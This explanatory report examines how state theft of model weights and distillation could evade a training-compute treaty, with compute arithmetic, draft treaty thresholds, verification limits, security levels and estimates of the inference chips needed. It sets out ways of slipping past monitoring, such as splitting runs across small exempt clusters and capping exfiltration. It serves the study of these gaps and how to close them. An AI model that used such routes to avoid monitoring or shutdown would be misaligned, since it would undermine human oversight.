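# Weight Theft and Distillation as Ways Around an AI Training-Compute Treaty

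## What a treaty on training compute measures

A training-compute treaty is an international agreement that limits artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. It targets computing power because advanced AI chips are expensive, specialised and made in a handful of factories, so inspectors can hope to find them and monitor their use. A state can get around the limit by stealing a rival's finished model, or by training its own model on the rival model's answers, a technique called distillation. Either way, the state gains capability without the large training run that inspectors look for.

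No treaty capping training compute is in force as of December 2026. Nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. It covers model evaluation, incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms but sets no limit on computing power (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). In another voluntary pledge, the White House accord of 29 September, six American companies accepted internal controls and outside audits on terms that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

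### How developers make and run a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to continue a text. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, usually the larger stage, the program works through trillions of tokens (units of text, each about three-quarters of an English word), predicts each next token, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, either by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. After that the weights stay fixed. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference.

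The usual measure of all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, and two rules of thumb give the cost:

- Training takes about 6 × active parameters × training tokens.
- Inference takes about 2 × active parameters for each token.

The active parameters are the weights that the model uses for any one token, which in many large models are only a small share of the total. The 2 is there because, for each token, the chip multiplies every active weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Training includes this forward pass and a backward pass, in which the chip works out how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which brings the total to six. Both rules leave out some work, such as the arithmetic for relating tokens across very long texts, but they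 are good enough for comparison with a cap set in powers of ten.

A developer that trains a model with 600 billion weights, 40 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens uses about 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating one token of output takes about 8 × 10^10 FLOP, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^13. The developer could produce about 45 billion such answers with the same compute as the training run.

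Training needs thousands of chips mainly because a single chip would take too long. The Nvidia H100, the common yardstick, can perform about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At half that speed, a realistic rate, one H100 would need about 230 years for the run above, and 3,000 would need about four weeks. The chips also need very fast links between them. Each processes a share of the data, but all of them update the same weights, so after every step they must exchange and combine their updates before starting the next.

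A single copy of the finished model has no such needs, but it must have enough chip memory for all its weights, including those that a given token does not use. At one byte per weight, 600 billion weights take up 600 gigabytes, which fits on eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A company with millions of customers runs many copies at once, but the copies do not have to communicate with one another.

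### A draft agreement and its thresholds

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, so their treaty is strict. The United States and China lead a coalition of states, form its first Executive Council and each hold a veto, while a technical body coordinates inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. The treaty is still a useful example because it is specific enough to test.

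| Computing power used in a run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Report beforehand and written approval from inspectors |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for post-training | Ban |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, for any training | Ban |

The draft defines a "training run" as any computation that optimises a model's weights, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as well as pre-training. It counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so developers cannot reduce the total by using less precise numbers. The post-training limit also applies to further training of models that predate the treaty, including those that anyone can already download. For a run in the reporting band, the developer must hand over all training code and data and may use only techniques from an approved list, and American and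 Chinese inspectors at the site must both consent. The technical body may grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The ban would have immediately restricted training at a scale developers had already reached. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit.

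The draft also requires monitoring of every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second connect their host machines, or if they work together on a task over any network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would exempt nearly all private owners, but it would cover three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building.

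Scher and colleagues chose the limits on cluster size and training compute to fit together. They calculate that 16 H100s running on 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in two years. An exempt cluster can therefore pass the reporting threshold in about a week without anyone noticing. It could in principle pass the ban threshold too, and the draft relies on two years being too long to be practical.

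Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but their draft treaty limits training compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance. Larger runs have also tended to produce more capable models, though this link weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about a ninth as much in two years, and a fixed cap would allow steadily more capable models. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and lets the technical body lower the thresholds at short notice.

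### How inspectors would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into three steps. Inspectors first locate the chips. They then exclude sites too small for a large training run, and verify that no such run is taking place at the remaining sites.

Large clusters are the easiest to find. A site with 100,000 H100s draws as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sales records, interviews with technicians and reports from whistleblowers help with smaller clusters, but smuggling makes the sales records less reliable. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.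 The draft treaty gives each state 120 days to find all its covered clusters and move them into declared facilities, but its appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips.

At declared sites, inspectors would combine cameras, power measurements and logs of the chips' work, and would re-run samples of that work to check the logs. The aim is for the operator to show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a banned run. Inspectors could also make use of training's need for fast links between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside, enough to pass text in and out but too slow for the constant exchange of corrections in training. MIRI's *Summary* of that study warns that close monitoring of large data centres gives cheats a reason to spread a run over many small ones, and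 that methods for doing so are improving.

The draft allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, with access within 24 hours, but they require consensus in the Executive Council. The council starts with only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence.

### Making a model and possessing one

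Every threshold in the draft applies to training. A finished model is a file, and copying a file involves no training. Someone who obtains the weights of a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train has therefore used no compute that counts toward the cap. Running the model is inference, which the draft permits without a FLOP limit. Monitors at a declared site would see the chips at work, but their task is to rule out banned training, and using a model to answer questions is not training, even if the model is stolen.

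None of the draft's fifteen articles regulates who may hold a model's weights or mentions theft or distillation. A few provisions are related. Article I bans the deployment of superintelligence as well as its development. Under Article XIII, when the technical body tests a model, states that didn't train it gain no access to it unless the owner agrees. Article XV requires a state that withdraws from the treaty to help certify that it will be unable to deploy systems above the thresholds. The technical body may ask for copies of the models from monitored runs, so the draft requires it to "maintain robust security practices", but it places no matching duty on the companies that hold the most capable models.

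Two nuclear treaties that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents show the difference between restricting an activity and restricting transfers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 restricted an activity, as a compute cap does, by limiting American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer their weapons to anyone. The draft has similar transfer rules for AI chips and the machines that make them, but none for weights.

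The omission follows from the premise that the halt will begin before anyone has trained a dangerous model, as Scher and colleagues want. They accept that once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training. As of August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed progress toward superintelligence through use alone. If a treaty comes into force later, when companies already have more capable models, that premise no longer holds, and who has copies of those models becomes as important as who is training new ones.

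Theft and distillation exploit the gap differently. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same abilities as the owner's model without doing any training, and needs only enough chips to run the copy.

Distillation imitates a model's behavior without taking its weights. The imitator puts questions to a rival's model (the teacher) and uses the answers to train a separate model (the student) to respond in the same way. This requires no break-in if the teacher is open to customers, but the student may fall well short of the original. The draft treats the student's training as a training run and counts it towards the cap, but that count excludes the far larger amount of computing that went into the teacher.

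The rules for estimating compute show how small the visible part can be. Suppose the imitator starts from an existing model with 8 billion active parameters and trains it on 100 billion tokens of answers from the 40-billion-parameter teacher described above. Training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^11, or about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the reporting threshold. Generating the answers takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, all of it permitted inference on the teacher's owner's own chips. A larger student would enter the reporting band, where inspectors would receive the training data and could refuse consent, although the draft does not tell them to treat a rival's answers as grounds for refusal.

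## What a thief gains by stealing a model's weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything the model learned in training. The largest open-weight models, which anyone may download, have about a trillion weights. At one byte each, these take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Companies that keep their weights private rarely disclose the size, but *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 take up terabytes.

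On the day of the theft, the copy performs as well as the original because weights do not change in use. Given the same text, both do the same arithmetic and get the same probabilities for the next token. Small differences in how chips round numbers can change the wording of an answer, but they don't make either model more capable.

The thief avoids the cost of training, which RAND reports as $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the copy, the thief needs only enough chips to run it and knowledge of the model's architecture, which is how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights. Many engineers need to know it, one of them could leak it from memory, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights file.

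### What the file leaves out

AI companies sell a service built around a model's weights. A thief who steals the weights file would have to replace the rest of the service or do without it. Nobody appears to have published how long replacing it takes, so the times below are rough estimates for a state with experienced engineers.

| Missing part | How a thief could replace it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
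| Serving software, which loads the weights and handles requests | Adapt free open-source programs to the architecture | Days to weeks |
| Agent tools, which let the model run code, search files and carry out long tasks | Adapt open-source tools or write new ones | Weeks to months |
| Training data | Collect public text, buy data, or generate examples with the stolen model | Months |
| Methods for building a successor | Research, recruit experts or steal again | Months to years |
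| Later updates | Steal each new version or train the copy further | Never complete |

The first version of the serving software can be inefficient, because a slow program gives the same answers as a fast one but uses more chip time. Agent tools matter more for capability, because a model that can only write text cannot test its own code or look up a document. These tools are also fairly easy to replace, and they sometimes leak. Anthropic accidentally made the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, public in March 2026, according to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

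A thief can run the stolen model without its training data and would need the data only to build another model. Much of that data comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, as RAND points out, so a determined state could gather a similar collection. Examples that a company commissioned from experts for post-training would be harder to match.

A stolen copy loses value over time because the thief doesn't get the owner's updates. But an intruder who is still in the owner's network when the next model is ready could copy that too. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

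The thief can also run the model without the owner's usage limits, and the owner cannot monitor the copy or switch it off.

### Stealing weights and stealing know-how

A spy might instead steal the know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the RAND study of weights, defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include better ways to train a model, refine it afterwards and run it efficiently.

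Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But the same insight can improve many generations of models, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to make every later model more useful. A thief who steals weights may also learn some of the techniques used to produce them.

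A compute cap limits the training in which a thief could use a stolen algorithmic insight, but the insight also makes each permitted run more productive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, in line with the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A state that stole a year's worth of such progress could achieve with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP what had previously taken 10^24, and inspectors who counted only FLOP would see just a smaller run.

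Insights are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but insights are also in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which insights can leak, six of them new to their study, such as drawing information out of staff and reading screens over their shoulders. Their main defence is compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. They define five insight security levels, based on the views of 20 experts. The strictest forbids remote work on protected insights, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site.

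### RAND's five security levels

The scale for insights follows the one RAND devised for weights after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level describes the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
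| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built up over decades |

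Each security level adds to the requirements of the one below. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops. SL3 adds software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them. SL4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. SL5 keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when they are in production use. The number of independent layers of defence doubles from two at SL3 to four at SL4, and again to eight at SL5.

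A treaty between great powers must account for attackers at SL4 and SL5. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful at the highest priority. Stealing a frontier model's weights could well be one of that handful.

The table's upper levels are less certain than they look. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most such operations, and in 2024 it judged that no company could yet build one.

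### Security at the leading companies

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the leading companies' security in 2026 as broadly equivalent to SL3. That level is too low to stop a capable state. A year earlier, in a conference talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some far behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with the companies, but called this a personal estimate because the companies do not publish their levels. Both sources are outside assessments, not audits, and the difference between them is weak evidence of progress.

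Some companies have adopted parts of SL4. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes controls that allow only approved programs to run, and limits on outgoing data. The network enforces those limits, but SL4 calls for hardware to do so.

Recent lapses suggest that simpler security problems remain. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a limited release. A month earlier, a misconfigured publishing system had revealed information about the model before Anthropic meant to announce it. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private details of the company's technology. The essay does not describe any of these incidents as a theft of weights, but they show that outsiders and contractors can get more access than a company intends.

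### What the SL5 standard demands

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March 2026, is voluntary and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

The draft places AI development on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the most capable models are kept in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks that run only tested and digitally signed code. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

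The buildings follow American standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They have shielding against electronic eavesdropping, no wireless devices and, where safety rules allow, no windows. Only staff who have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting may enter unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The AI chips must keep the weights secret even from the computers that house the chips. Existing chips don't fully meet this requirement, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that customers must ask for it while manufacturers are still designing the next generation.

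Several security problems remain open. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model. Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure against a state, which would make it hard to spread training over several locations.

The standard is written mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, on a network that the public can't reach. A company that sells access to its best model would therefore need another way to protect the copies that serve customers. RAND noted in 2024 that protecting such copies at SL5 still required new hardware. Even if the Task Force meets its schedule, the leading models will spend at least another year or two below SL5. If the companies really are at SL3, they are exposed to states' standard operations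 as well as their most ambitious ones.

### Limiting outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data works even if the defenders never notice the intruder. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network. The owner can set a low cap because weights take up far more space than the text users need.

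Suppose a model writes a billion tokens a day, at about two bytes per token, or about 2 gigabytes in total. If the owner capped outgoing data at that level, copying a one-terabyte file of weights would take 500 days, even if the thief used the entire allowance. Compression helps the defender because text generally compresses better than weights. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to shrink chat text to about 9% of its size without losing any of it. The owner could then lower the cap to 0.18 gigabytes a day, and the theft would take about 15 years.

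A cap on outgoing data protects a very popular model less well, because the cap has to be high enough for the model's legitimate output. Serving a trillion tokens a day would mean sending out 180 gigabytes daily even after compression, enough for a thief to copy out the weights in less than a week. Thiergart and colleagues accept this limitation and call for other controls where a model is not much larger than the output that has to leave. Some experts RAND consulted considered caps extremely useful and cheap, while others expected them to fail and to disrupt legitimate work.

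Rinberg and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement. A smaller model writes the full reply and puts questions to the most capable model, which sends out only yes-or-no answers. In their tests, ten such answers closed between 23% and 72% of the gap between a small and a large model on easier benchmarks, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. But on the easier benchmarks, the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions, so most of that gain came from the small model checking its own work.

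A network cap cannot stop someone from walking out with a drive, which is one reason the higher levels include guards and vetting. The cap is also a poor defence against distillation, because the imitator uses answers that the owner sends out on purpose.

### The public record of thefts

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. Its examples are a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Both models became available to the public, and RAND attributes neither leak to a state.

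Other known cases involve different assets. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents related to chip design, which contain know-how rather than weights. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

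The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the great majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the owner might not notice the theft, and outsiders would have little to observe if a state ran the copy in secret.

### Models that have not been released

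Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, so it works only on models that the imitator can query. A thief who has broken into a network can take any weights stored there, including those of models that the thief could not have queried.

The most capable models are probably among those that companies use only internally, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Companies also keep versions for research. Some lack the usual safeguards, and others have had extra training to bring out dangerous abilities, so that staff can measure the worst a model could do. A thief who took one of these would have less work to do than one who took the public version.

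An imitator may be able to collect answers from a model that is closed to the general public. One group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, and an imitator with the same access could have done so. But such access lasts only until the company notices and closes the account, whereas the company cannot recall a stolen file.

The difference may grow as companies use AI to do more of their own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of frontier models' value to come from internal research rather than from serving customers. Such a company has less reason to release its best model, which makes stealing it more attractive to a rival that wants the same capability.

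## The computing power needed to run a stolen model

A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) points out that a cluster of only a few chips can run it. A state that wants a stolen model to do the work of a large organisation needs many more chips, because it must run thousands or even millions of copies at once.

### Memory and arithmetic

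Three things limit how much text a set of chips can produce: the memory for the weights, the memory for the working state of each conversation, and the arithmetic for each token.

The chips' memory must hold all the weights, usually at 8 bits (one byte) each. Some developers store them at 4 bits, which halves the memory needed.

The chips must also keep some intermediate results for every token in a conversation. Otherwise the model would have to process the whole text again each time it added a token. Engineers call this store the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" in it. In the standard design, its size in bytes is:

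2 × layers × attention heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

An attention head is a part of the model that relates tokens to one another. The formula includes the 2 because each head stores both a key and a value. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) applies the formula to Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. If each head stored its own keys and values, a single conversation of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, would need 336 gigabytes, more than four H100s have. The real model needs about 42 gigabytes because groups of heads share keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 compresses them further, to a fifty-seventh of the standard size. Memory per conversation therefore depends heavily on a model's design, and a thief has to work with the stolen model's design.

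The arithmetic is about two operations per active parameter for each token.

### Why chips run below their peak

A model first reads the input, processing many tokens in parallel, and then writes the output one token at a time. Reading keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that writing often leaves these units idle, because the chips have to fetch the weights from memory for each new token and then do very little arithmetic with them.

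Operators reduce the waste by advancing many conversations together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a single chip running a model that uses all its weights for every token. The time needed to add one token to every conversation is the longer of these two:

- Memory time = bytes of weights ÷ memory speed
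- Arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × number of conversations ÷ arithmetic speed

An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second and performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. With one-byte weights, reading the weights takes as long as doing the arithmetic when the chip serves about 295 conversations at once. With fewer conversations, the arithmetic units spend part of the time waiting for memory. A model that uses only 3% of its weights for each token needs about 30 times as many conversations, or roughly 9,000, to keep those units busy, because it does much less arithmetic per byte read.

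Chips also fall short of their rated speeds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, compared its theoretical model of inference with 111 test runs on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts real speeds at about 65% of peak for arithmetic and 30% for memory. The memory figure includes time lost moving data between chips.

### A worked example

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Suppose a state stole a model this size and ran it on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would exempt from monitoring.

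1. The weights take up about 1 terabyte at 8 bits each. The chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the weights fit, with 280 gigabytes to spare.
2. Each token takes 2 × 32 billion, or 6.4 × 10^10, operations.
3. At their 16-bit peak, the chips perform 16 × 989 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10^16, operations per second. At 10% of peak they perform about 1.6 × 10^15.
4. Dividing the operations per second by the operations per token gives roughly 25,000 tokens per second.
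5. If each agent (a copy of the model working on a task by itself) writes 50 tokens per second, the chips can run about 500 agents.

On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100-equivalents can run about 300,000 agents. An agent running continuously generates 4.3 million tokens a day. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees used AI to produce about 1 million tokens of output per person per day.

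The spare memory is enough for short conversations. Epoch AI calculates that Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes of working state for a conversation of 8,500 tokens, so 500 agents would need about 140 gigabytes.

Memory speed is a bigger problem. Each time the chips generate one token for all 500 agents, they must read about 1.14 terabytes of weights and working state. Sixteen H100s can read at most about 54 terabytes per second, which allows 47 tokens per second for each agent. At the 30% efficiency that Epoch AI found, each agent gets about 14. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, can roughly triple that, to a total of about 21,000 tokens per second. Even then, 500 agents is close to the most that 16 H100s could support.

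Tests on H100s suggest a much lower number. In February 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis measured how fast the chips could run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 37 billion active parameters. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports that when every user received 50 tokens per second, each chip processed only 74 tokens per second, eight-ninths of them input tokens. At that rate, 16 H100s would support two or three agents. With slower replies, the best result was 1,376 tokens per second per chip, about 10% of peak.

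Newer chips with more memory can process more tokens per second. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but its memory is faster and holds 141 gigabytes instead of 80. In SemiAnalysis's *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, each chip processed 982 tokens per second at the same speed per user, enough for about 35 agents on 16 chips. Differences in serving software may account for some of the gain.

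Large deployments are also more efficient. The operator can spread the weights over many chips, so each chip holds a small part of the model and applies it to many conversations. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that a provider needs several servers to host large models of this type effectively. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100s, in which some servers processed input and others generated output. Each eight-chip server generating output produced 22,300 tokens per second, about 20% of peak.

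DeepSeek's own service offers a check under ordinary conditions. It generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). DeepSeek used an average of about 1,800 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Each chip therefore generated about 1,070 output tokens per second, or 8% of peak.

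The 10% assumption is therefore reasonable for 10,000 chips at one site but optimistic for 16 chips. A state that split 10,000 chips into 625 exempt clusters of 16 would probably run far fewer agents than if it kept them at one site.

### Larger models

The sizes of closed frontier models are not public, but Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token. If half the price was profit, as Epoch AI assumes, GPT-5.5 cost nearly four times as much to run. If cost rises in proportion to size, that would suggest GPT-5.5 has about 120 billion active parameters, but differences in design and chips could make this estimate badly wrong.

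The table shows how many agents 10,000 H100-equivalents could run at 50 tokens per second each, for models of three sizes.

| Active parameters | At 1% of peak | At 10% of peak | At 20% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 30,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 100 billion | 10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 300 billion | 3,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 |

At 10% of peak performance, 16 H100s would run about 160 agents with 100 billion active parameters, or about 50 with 300 billion, if all the weights fit in memory, which they might not. Kimi K3, the model in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on H200*, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Even at 4 bits, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, slightly more than 16 H100s can hold. If frontier models keep growing, the draft treaty's exempt clusters will become too small to run them unless operators compress the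 weights further.

### Longer reasoning

A model often does better on a hard problem if it writes out a long chain of reasoning or makes several attempts. Researchers call this inference scaling, and it increases the computing power each task needs. At 25,000 tokens per second, the 16 H100s in the example generate about 2.2 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 2 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, but only about 20,000 answers if each takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. If the model also makes 100 attempts at each problem, a day's output is enough for only about 200 problems.

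Long tasks also use more memory. At 128,000 tokens, a conversation with Kimi K2.6 needs about 4.2 gigabytes of working state. The 280 gigabytes left over in the example would hold about 65 such conversations, so memory would limit the number of agents well before arithmetic speed did.

Epoch AI estimated how fast all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate text if they all ran Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input, the total fell to 500 million. The estimate treats every request as new, but an operator can save the model's working state and reuse it, as DeepSeek's service did for 56% of its input tokens. The drop would therefore probably be smaller for agents that work on the same text for hours.

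Barnett suggests that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference, it may need large clusters that inspectors already monitor. Small hidden clusters would then be less useful to a thief. A state could still run the model on declared chips, which the draft treaty allows.

Improvements in hardware and software reduce the number of chips a thief needs to run a stolen model. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* reports that better serving software roughly tripled the output per chip on long programming tasks. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A state could therefore run more copies of the same stolen model each year, even if its stock of chips grew slowly.

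### Strategic scale

Strategic scale is the number of copies a state must run at once for a stolen model to make a real difference to a particular task. No published standard sets this number, so the copy counts in the table are rough guesses. The chip counts follow from the assumption of 10% of peak, except where memory sets the minimum.

| Task | Copies at once | H100-equivalents, 32 billion active | H100-equivalents, 300 billion active |
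|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a narrow question about a weapon | A few | 16 | 40 or more |
| Cyber operations against many targets | 5,000 | 160 | 1,500 |
| Automating AI research | 300,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Serving one profession worldwide | 4 million to 80 million | 130,000 to 2.6 million | 1.2 million to 24 million |

For a narrow weapons question, the quality of the answer matters more than how many copies of the model the state can run. A few agents could work on the question for weeks, and the state would still need materials, equipment and tests. The only firm computing requirement is enough memory to hold the weights.

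Cyber operations are easier to divide, because thousands of agents can each examine a different program or network. But even if the estimate for small clusters is ten times too low, 5,000 agents with 32 billion active parameters would need only about 1,600 chips.

The computing power needed for AI research is harder to estimate because researchers also need chips for experiments. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could make algorithms much more efficient through inference alone. If so, a state could make progress without a large training run, but it would still have to test its ideas, and the treaty restricts both training and research. The leading companies use far more chips than the figures in the table. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for training,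 experiments and inference combined.

The last row comes from Epoch AI's estimate of demand from software engineers. If all the engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. A whole economy would need more, although many users could make do with smaller models.

### The chips that states hold

Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That implies a world total of about 20 million at the end of 2025, of which Chinese companies owned just over 5%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites 1.12 million for China, also from Epoch AI's data.

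These estimates leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the smuggled chips at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the 1.12 million gives China about 1.8 million at the end of 2025.

In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs data to reach a similar estimate, that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

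Other states have far less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the roles of the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan as marginal.

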